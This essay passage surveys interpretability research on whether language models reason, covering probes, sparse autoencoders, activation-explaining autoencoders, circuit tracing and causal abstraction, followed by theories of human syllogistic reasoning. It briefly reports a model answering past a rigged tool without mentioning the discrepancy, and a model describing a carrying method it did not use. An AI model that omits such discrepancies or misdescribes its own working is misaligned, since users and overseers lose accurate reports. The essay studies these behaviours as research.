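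Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an early transformer. They gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

This is probably because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a sentence containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful". If so, the comparison with the salmon is slightly unfair, because the information the probe detects is in the activations. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed anything about sentiment.

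Méloux and colleagues suggest running the same analysis on randomised copies of a model and counting only what the trained model adds. In their tests of probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this test "a very low bar", and passing it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe decodes. Showing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes, as Goedecke also advises.

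### A direction for reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning itself in four open models with seven to nine billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They sorted questions into those that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5 + 2) ∗ 3?", and those that call for memory, such as the capital of the USA. They assigned whole collections of questions to one group or the other, counting school maths problems as reasoning and factual trivia as memory. For MMLU-Pro, a mixed set of exam questions, they had GPT-4o score each question from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as reasoning.

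They did not even need to train a classifier. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, just before the model began to answer, and subtracted the average for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}.$$

The position of a new question's activations along $r$ then indicates which group the question resembles. This worked across subjects, languages and question formats. In Llama, the order of the MMLU-Pro questions along $r$ closely matched their order by GPT-4o's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Mistral, the correlation was 0.75. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the two groups.

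However, the activations come from before the model has answered anything, so $r$ might reflect only what kind of question it has received. A model could recognise a maths question without solving it.

The steering test is some evidence against this. Hong and colleagues added a multiple of $r$ to the activations on reasoning questions and subtracted one on memory questions, after tuning the amount on separate examples. Accuracy rose by between 0.8 and 15.5 percentage points in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test and stayed the same in the other two, so the direction affects the answers. They also picked 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position along $r$ disagreed with GPT-4o's label. Llama got 21% of these right after steering, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it had got them all wrong before, so its score could not have fallen.

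Their comparison of two sets of maths problems is more informative. GSM8K is well known and may have leaked into the models' training text. GSM-Symbolic contains variants of its problems with changed numbers and other details. When the researchers steered the models away from $r$, accuracy fell more on the variants than on the originals. If $r$ represented only the kind of question, accuracy should have fallen about equally on both sets, since they contain the same kind. The researchers suggest that the models partly remember the originals and need something else for the variants. Whatever $r$ represents, it seems to matter more when the models can rely less on memory.

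### Features that respond to words

A probe finds only the properties that its training labels mark. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns many features from activations without labels, and researchers try to interpret the features afterwards.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained one on a version of Llama with eight billion weights that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. At each token, it takes an activation $x$ of 4,096 numbers and computes a strength for each of 65,536 features. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from those strengths:

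$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert.$$

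The first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. After training on a billion tokens, the autoencoder used about 85 features per token and accounted for 84.2% of the variation in the activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this procedure rewards features that people can understand. Someone has to look at the passages where a feature is strongest and name it. The name can fit those passages well and still be wrong, if it describes something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to.

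Galichin and colleagues used vocabulary to look for reasoning features. They compared DeepSeek-R1's working with plain solutions to the same problems and chose ten words, like "perhaps" and "alternatively", that were far more common in the working and that either linguists associate with thinking aloud or the researchers themselves judged to mark reasoning. They scored every feature by its activity around those words, inspected the top 200, and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

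They then strengthened individual features while the model worked. On a set of 500 maths problems, most of the 46 features made little difference, though nine helped and eight did some harm. They tested seven of these features further, and with the best one, the model's score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 53.3% to 66.7%. That is four more problems out of 30, so luck could explain much of the increase. Strengthening some features made the model's answers longer, but this one made them slightly shorter, so extra writing does not explain the increase.

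A feature chosen for its activity around "perhaps" may detect only that word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature, typically three, into passages of ordinary text.

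Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination and counting small effects. For the autoencoder that Galichin's team had trained, the figures were 77% and 59% on two datasets. Ma and colleagues selected features by a different method, so this is not a direct retest of the 46 features.

The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, Gemini generated a description of what it might detect, text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that had activated it before. Every feature was activated by some of the text without reasoning and not by some of the paraphrased reasoning, so none of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature. One text without reasoning that activated a feature was a complaint that began "Okay, the biggest issue with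 this coffee machine is the noise".

These results are a good reason to distrust the label "reasoning" on any single feature found this way, but a much weaker reason to think that the models don't reason. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, and they offer a mathematical argument for why a sparse autoencoder might miss it. One feature can capture a word like "wait" because the word looks much the same every time. Working through a problem takes a different form each time, so representing it would take many features, which the autoencoder's training penalizes. The autoencoder may therefore represent the word but not the reasoning, even if both are in the activations.

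### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither labels nor a fixed set of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes how they train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the vector. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

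In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method of tracing influences inside the model supported this account.

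The separate check was necessary because verbalizers produce false claims. They often get the general theme right and the details wrong, for instance by naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Readers can easily catch errors about the text by reading it, but they can't check a claim about what the model believed that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in other models, longer training made the explanations better at predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

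Šekrst and Geld raise the deeper objection that a description can identify something and still be false. If a guest at a party asks about "the doctor by the window", the host will know who is meant even if she is a dentist. Similarly, a good reconstruction shows that the sentence contains enough information to identify the activation, but the sentence can do that without being true.

Goedecke's argument also applies to a verbalizer, which is a whole language model and so about as capable as a probe can be. Its developers acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations reflected the verbalizer's own processing instead of the monitored model's.

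Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried the method on mathematical reasoning that the model doesn't write down. They told Qwen3-8B to answer maths problems with just a number, and applied a verbalizer at the last token before the answer. Another model then judged whether the verbalizer's text mentioned a technique plausible for that problem and answer. The verbalizer's score on this test rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving, so better reconstruction, which the training rewards, doesn't guarantee more useful text. The test is also lenient, because a verbalizer that had identified the problem could name a plausible technique whether or not Qwen had used it.

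### Where the labels come from

Better controls and larger samples can address many of these problems, but someone still has to decide which examples to label "reasoning".

Suppose the two engineers who disagreed about whether the calculator reasons each label the same thousand questions and train a probe on the same activations. One counts routine arithmetic as reasoning and the other doesn't. Both probes might reach 95% accuracy on held-out questions, because each engineer used their own rule to label both the training and test questions. The scores would show that a probe can recover either rule from the activations, but they would give no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

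In their study of reasoning and memory, for example, Hong and colleagues used "(5 + 2) ∗ 3" as a reasoning question. One of their memory questions gave the speed of a sound wave in air and asked how fast a wave with four times the frequency would travel. Llama answered that it would travel at a quarter of the speed, and Hong and colleagues attributed the mistake to "overthinking". But a physics teacher might well say that a student who sees that the frequency makes no difference has reasoned better than one who solves the arithmetic question.

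Hong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with people's ratings of a sample and found strong agreement, which shows that the scores follow what people ordinarily mean by a question that needs reasoning. But these are ratings of the questions, so they don't show whether the model reasons when it answers them. The researchers recognise this, since they suspect that models answer some maths problems from memory.

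The same difficulty affects the negative results. To reject a feature, Ma and colleagues needed examples of text without reasoning, which Gemini supplied. But someone who lists a coffee machine's faults to decide whether to return it is arguably reasoning. If so, when a feature responds to the complaint, that response is not evidence against the feature.

Activations might give us reason to prefer one way of labelling questions over others. If one sorting rule separated the activations much more cleanly than its rivals, held up in new languages and subjects, and predicted which interventions help, that would be evidence of a real division in how the model works. The direction that Hong's team found meets some of these conditions. Such a division would be worth knowing about whatever we called it, but to call one side "reasoning" we would still need the bridge principle that processing of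 that kind is reasoning.

Boppana's team mostly avoided the problem, since anyone can check whether a model ended up choosing option B. They face it only when they call some of the working "genuine" reasoning. Verbalizers have the problem too, although nobody labels their training examples. If a verbalizer's output says that a model is "reasoning about the grader", the word "reasoning" is used as it is in the text the language model was trained on.

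When a definition is unclear, scientists often train a classifier on cases that everyone agrees about and apply it to the disputed ones. A probe for reasoning could work this way if everyone agreed that some activations came from a language model reasoning. But a sceptic who thinks that language models only retrieve patterns would say that every example labelled "reasoning" is mislabelled.

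## What changing activations can show

Experiments that alter activations avoid this problem, because nobody has to label examples as "reasoning". Researchers pick something specific that a model may have worked out on the way to its answer, such as which state Dallas is in. They change the activations that seem to represent it and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

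The simplest method of this kind is activation patching. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas".

1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt and note its scores for "Austin" and "Sacramento".
3. Run it on the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and one word position, replace the residual stream with the list saved from the Oakland run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered list.
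4. Note the two scores again.

Let $d$ be the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Austin". The effect of the copied activation is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Dallas}}}{d_{\text{Oakland}} - d_{\text{Dallas}}}.$$

Suppose $d$ is −6 on the Dallas prompt, 4 on the Oakland prompt and 2 after the copying. The effect is 8/10, which means that copying that one list moved $d$ 80% of the way from its Dallas value to its Oakland value. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the difference between the prompts affects the answer.

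A large effect shows where the relevant information is, but not what it is. The copied list might represent the city (Oakland), the state (California) or the capital (Sacramento), and any of the three would make the model more likely to answer "Sacramento". To find out whether the model works out the state first, researchers have to change a smaller part of the activation.

### From Dallas to Austin

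Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have inferred Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers first trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feedforward parts with 30 million features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a feedforward part's input to predict what that part will add to the residual stream. With attention held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the researchers could calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones on a given prompt and draw the result as a graph. They grouped the features by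 hand and gave the groups names like "Texas" and "say a capital".

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activated "say a capital". Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" then promoted "say Austin". The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the graph's claims on the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

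The researchers then ran the Oakland prompt to find the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt mentioned California, so the later layers must have taken the state from the altered features and found its capital. Swapping in places that are not US states required a stronger intervention, which suggests that such places fit the mechanism less well.

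The direct connection means the model uses a shortcut as well as two-step reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two-step reasoning as genuine, and they found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt they studied.

### Adding 36 and 59

The same team also traced how the model adds two-digit numbers, and a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer by combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "near 92". Another path dealt only with the last digits, where a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92.

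When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which is the original tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

The answer 98 would also fit the method taught in schools, since 39 + 59 = 98, but the intermediate features are evidence against that method. Someone who carries a 1 needs the ones column to get the tens digit right, but when the researchers disrupted the model's last-digit path, the "near 92" features hardly changed.

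When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process. The model's account of its method was therefore wrong. Only the activations could show this, because the answer was right and the explanation described a valid way to reach it.

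The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the next entry in a table of astronomical measurements and the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, so it is not a memory of one particular sum. In the citation, replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

### What the graphs leave out

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

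In the companion paper, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the feedforward parts of a smaller, 18-layer research model with the imitation. The resulting model's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back what the imitation misses as unexplained "error" terms. The method also takes the attention as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. The graph predicts the effects of an intervention fairly well one layer later, but less accurately with each further layer.

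These gaps matter a great deal for a claim like "Claude usually answers in steps", but less for the Dallas example, because the researchers did the swap in the real model and its answer changed as predicted.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a broader study that uses no transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for representations that a model could put into words if required. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to all of them.

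Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens to later outputs when one nudges an activation slightly. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list after the last layer at the same or a later position, then

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction is a table of how much a small change in each number at layer $\ell$ changes each number in the final list. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 general prompts. Combining the average with the model's usual conversion of the final list into scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model slightly more likely, on average across varied contexts, to say "spider" now or later.

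To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each concept's direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

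Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept for a random alternative produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might contain some "8", in which case the swap would alter the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

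They also tested whether these directions matter more than others. They found each intermediate concept by a separate method, averaging activations over prompts that imply it, and split the result into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but it did most of the work in 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
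|---|---|
| The lens directions alone | 60% |
| The lens part of the separately found concept | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder acts mostly by changing the lens part in later layers.

When Opus 4.5 answered 49 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens readings showed a sequence of steps. The top reading was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments showed that the same layers mattered for the answer.

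In other experiments, some tasks didn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Evidently the model represented the language in more than one form, and used a different form to continue the passage than to answer questions about it.

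The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output, and the effect was similarly selective. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and judging the tone of a text hardly changed. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This fits Levy and colleagues' comparison of written working to notes on a whiteboard.

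But the swaps often fail. The researchers asked sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent, and made the same swap regardless of the question. The answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, and that it shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them.

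### What the reviewers accepted

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their reviews as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. They saw many parallels between the model and the brain but also differences, such as the model's lack of the loops that keep activity going in the brain without new input. These differences are relevant to whether the model is conscious, which is the neuroscientists' main interest, but they are relevant to whether it reasons only if reasoning requires a workspace like the brain's.

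The consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long found strong evidence that the models have some privileged representations, but were not convinced that these form a single system. They point out that the lens picks out directions because they influence the model's output, so those directions should be expected to have wide effects. This is a good objection to treating wide effects as evidence of a shared workspace. It weighs less against the Spanish experiment, since a direction that merely had wide effects should have disrupted the continuation too.

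In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, considers a rival explanation for the two-step questions. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might register a general "Frenchness" from the word "champagne" and, in parallel, register that it needs a capital city. Adding the two could give "Paris" without the model first identifying the country. Swapping "France" for "Italy" would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness.

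If the rival explanation were right, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well in the same layers. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the answer, so Nanda thinks the rival explanation is unlikely there and accepts that models store intermediate results and use them. But when Nanda's group repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed to replicate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, that the model was too weak or that the group had made mistakes. Until the cause is known, the evidence for separate steps is considerably stronger for Claude than for language models in general.

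### Planning with renamed blocks

The experiments so far concern answers that a model gives immediately. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) altered activations while a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, was writing a long chain of thought. The task was to rearrange blocks by picking them up and stacking them according to fixed rules. The model solved 96% of the puzzles in the ordinary version and about a third in the "mystery" version, which replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack".

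The researchers made up 14 more sets of names and recorded the activations at each action word as the model worked. Over the first 7,000 tokens or so, the activations for the same action under different names became more alike. The activations for "attack" seem to have gradually come to represent what the word meant in the puzzle instead of what it usually means.

To test whether this helped the model, they took the later, adapted activations from puzzles it had solved and mixed them into its activations early on in other puzzles. Where the word for an action appeared, they used two parts of the original activation $h$ to one part of the adapted vector $v$,

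$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v,$$

and then rescaled the result to its original length. From about layer 20 onwards, adapted vectors helped more than random ones, and vectors averaged over all the sets of names helped most. The average gain was at most about three percentage points, though it reached ten in some cases. In the first ten layers, random vectors helped too, perhaps because they blurred the misleading everyday meanings of the words.

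The adapted activations have a modest effect. Subtracting them lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues also mention that the model stayed reasonably accurate when they replaced the activations for every action with the same vector. It must therefore have worked out much of what it needed from other sources, perhaps its own written text.

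They hold that true reasoning requires a model to adapt its representations to new problems instead of retrieving ready-made solutions. This bridge principle makes adaptation necessary for reasoning but does not make it sufficient. The difference matters because, in their own comparison, the model that QwQ was trained from showed much the same adaptation in its activations when it was given QwQ's chains of thought, yet it solves practically none of the mystery puzzles by itself.

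When one set of names consisted of random strings, QwQ recognised the familiar puzzle, translated the strings back and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers conclude that it had seen something similar in training. The same model can apparently recall the solution to a problem under one set of names and have to work it out under another, so whether a model retrieves or reasons may have no single answer, even for one type of puzzle.

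### More than one lookup

In the best cases, interventions show that a model computes an intermediate result before its answer and that the answer depends on this result. A plain lookup table, like Block's conversation machine, contains nothing that corresponds to "Texas". If the model had stored the whole Dallas question with the answer "Austin", there would be no intermediate result to replace with a different state, and no reason for the replacement to produce that state's capital.

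This does not rule out retrieval. Going from Dallas to Texas is presumably recall, and so is going from Texas to Austin. The last-digit path also uses what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup table features. Kambhampati could accept all these results and describe them as a chain of small retrievals.

Under the definition in Quanta Magazine, reasoning links intermediate steps that follow from each other, so a chain of small retrievals can be reasoning. Goedecke's definition has further requirements, including that the model consider several approaches, and researchers can look for that too by changing activations. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active, and features for gallbladder disease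 became active more weakly. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. So the model had represented two explanations and could act on either. This meets part of Goedecke's definition, though the experiment didn't test whether the model can notice when it has gone wrong.

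These experiments all used short problems. None traced a research-level proof, the kind of achievement Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Saying that a model "finds the state, then its capital" means claiming that the network carries out a particular simple algorithm. Researchers can test such claims with a method called causal abstraction. They write down the algorithm, propose which activations correspond to each of its variables, and check whether changing the activations has the same effect as changing the variables.

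A network that answers (4 + 5) × 3 with 27 might add first and then multiply, or multiply each number by 3 and then add the products. Both methods always give the same answer, so no test of the network's outputs could distinguish them. But copying an intermediate value from another problem, such as (1 + 1) × 7, into the network affects the two methods differently.

| | Add, then multiply | Multiply, then add |
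|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values for (4 + 5) × 3 | 9 | 12 and 15 |
| Value copied from (1 + 1) × 7 | 2, replacing the 9 | 7, replacing the 12 |
| New answer | 2 × 3 = 6 | 7 + 15 = 22 |

The researcher patches the activations that supposedly hold the sum. If the network now answers 6, it behaves as the first algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. The "California" swap is in effect one such trial.

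In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that many different algorithms can match the same network, so this test may not identify the one the network runs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) argued that the test is vacuous unless one restricts how activations may correspond to the algorithm's variables. With sufficiently flexible maps between the two, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights.

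The sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the network adds first, and a researcher wants to show that it multiplies first. Multiplying first would give 22 in this trial. An unrestricted map can translate "first product 7, second product 15" into any activation, including one that the network would ordinarily have for 11 × 2. The remaining layers then output 22, and the trial counts as a success, even though the map, not the network, combined the two products. The same worry applies to a probe that has learned German by itself.

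### Walls that run programs

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before language models. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple type. Suppose the program alternates between states A and B for seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states during those minutes $r_1$ to $r_7$. If we define A as "$r_1$, $r_3$, $r_5$ or $r_7$" and B as "$r_2$, $r_4$ or $r_6$", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. John Searle made the same point about the wall behind him, arguing that it has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the word processor WordStar. He concluded that whether something is running a program depends on how an observer describes it.

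If so, we would learn little about a language model from the claim that it runs a two-step algorithm. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's definition covers only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would have happened if the input or state had been different. If Searle had pressed a key, WordStar would have displayed a letter, but nothing suggests that the wall's molecules would have moved in the corresponding way.

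Chalmers noticed that this condition was not quite enough. If a rock contained a dial that recorded all its inputs, one could label each possible record with the state the program would be in after those inputs, and the labels would be right even for inputs that never occurred. He therefore also required the program's state to have several parts, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, with the parts affecting each other as the program specifies.

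Activation patching meets the first of Chalmers's conditions, because it tests what the network does when an intermediate state is different. No one has run a comparable test on a wall. The untrained networks are more like the rock with the dial. If their activations still distinguish one input from another, a flexible enough map can attach any label to them. This is why the requirement of separate parts is important. In transformers, a concept usually doesn't have its own neurons, so the nearest equivalent is to require that each variable have its own direction in the activations.

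### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only simple maps, in which a variable corresponds to one or a few directions. Such a map can't itself multiply numbers or look up capitals. But the restriction assumes that networks store information as directions, a hypothesis that could be false in some cases. A researcher who allows only directions will miss a variable that the model stores in a more complicated way, while one who allows any map will find the variable whether or not the model stores it. This is the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues refer to in their title.

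Another safeguard is to decide what features or directions represent before testing them. Lindsey and colleagues identified "California" on the Oakland prompt and chose their groups of features before measuring what the interventions did. Gurnee and colleagues computed their directions from general text, so nobody had adjusted the "ant" direction to make the model answer 6. Using directions this way assumes that they mean the same thing in different contexts. Swapping France for China correctly changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent, so the assumption must hold to some extent. But more than half of those 192 trials failed at normal strength, so it is far from universally true, at least for the directions that this lens finds.

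Researchers can also try the same kind of map on a network with random weights, as Méloux and colleagues recommended for probes. They can also look for interventions that would have different effects under rival algorithms. Nanda's comparison of "France" with "Paris" and the check on whether the "near 92" features depend on the last digits were both tests of this kind. No finite number of tests excludes every rival, because two algorithms might differ only on numbers that nobody has tried. Saul Kripke raised this problem about people who add.

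These restrictions leave some choice of map, but much less than in Putnam's rock example. The two-step account of the Dallas answer uses features chosen in advance from another prompt, and it correctly predicted an answer the model would not have given without the intervention. Someone who rejects this account because *some* map will fit anything should also doubt that a pocket calculator multiplies, since engineers need a map to read its voltages as 68 and 340.

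## Whether human reasoning gives a standard to compare against

Suppose a researcher had worked out every step by which a language model reaches an answer. To say whether it reasons the way a person does, they would also have to know which steps a person takes. This suggests an argument against activation tracking that would hold however good the measurements became:

1. To show that a language model reasons as people do, or that it doesn't, one needs an account of how people reason.
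2. Nobody has a good account of how people reason.
3. So nobody can show either.

The argument is valid, so it is sound if its premises are true. Its conclusion is limited, though, because a model that doesn't reason as people do might still reason in a different way.

Psychologists have run experiments on reasoning for more than a hundred years, many of them on syllogisms, in which a conclusion does or doesn't follow from two premises about all, some or none of a group. There are only 64 possible pairs of premises, so syllogistic reasoning ought to be the kind of human reasoning that psychologists understand best.

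### One syllogism and five theories

All of the artists are bakers. Some of the bakers are chemists. What follows about the artists and the chemists?

Nothing definite follows, because the bakers who are chemists may not include any of the artists. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Theories of the Syllogism*, pooled six experiments in which people drew their own conclusions. For premises of this form, 70% of the answers were "Some of the artists are chemists" and only 16% were "nothing follows". A theory of how people reason should explain both answers.

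On the mental logic view, people apply rules of inference like those in a logic textbook. No sequence of such rules leads from these premises to a conclusion about artists and chemists, so PSYCOP, Lance Rips's detailed theory of this kind, predicts the answer "nothing follows". The mistake that most people make must then be explained in some other way.

Johnson-Laird's mental model theory holds that people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises. They might picture one artist who is both a baker and a chemist, another who is a baker but not a chemist, and a separate chemist. Some of the artists are then chemists. A more careful person looks for a counterexample and splits the first individual into an artist who bakes and a baker who is a chemist. The premises are still true, but no artist is a chemist. So the theory explains both answers. It also predicts a third, "Some of the chemists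 are artists", which hardly anyone gave.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford think that people are adapted to uncertainty and use shortcuts that usually lead to probable conclusions. One shortcut is to take the quantifier of the less informative premise, which here is "some". Another determines the word order. If the less informative premise begins with one of the two groups to be connected, the conclusion begins with that group too. Otherwise, it begins with the group that premise doesn't mention. Here the premise begins with the bakers, so the conclusion begins with the artists. These shortcuts give the most common answer, including its word order, without imagined individuals or logic. But the theory doesn't predict the answer "nothing follows" for these premises.

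Two-process theories attribute the common answer to quick intuition and the correct one to slower deliberation. They can incorporate parts of the other theories, and Johnson-Laird's theory has both an intuitive and a deliberative system. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird complain that most two-process theories don't specify how the intuitive system works. An experiment that allowed people only ten seconds offers a clue. When nothing followed from the premises, people gave the right answer 50% of the time if the terms came in the order of the artists example, and 86% of the time if both premises began with the shared term. A rule based only on the words "all", "some" and "no" can't explain that difference.

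Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. On their view, people are lazy about checking their own conclusions and much better at finding faults in someone else's. So someone who would accept "Some of the artists are chemists" as their own conclusion should be more likely to see the problem if an opponent said it.

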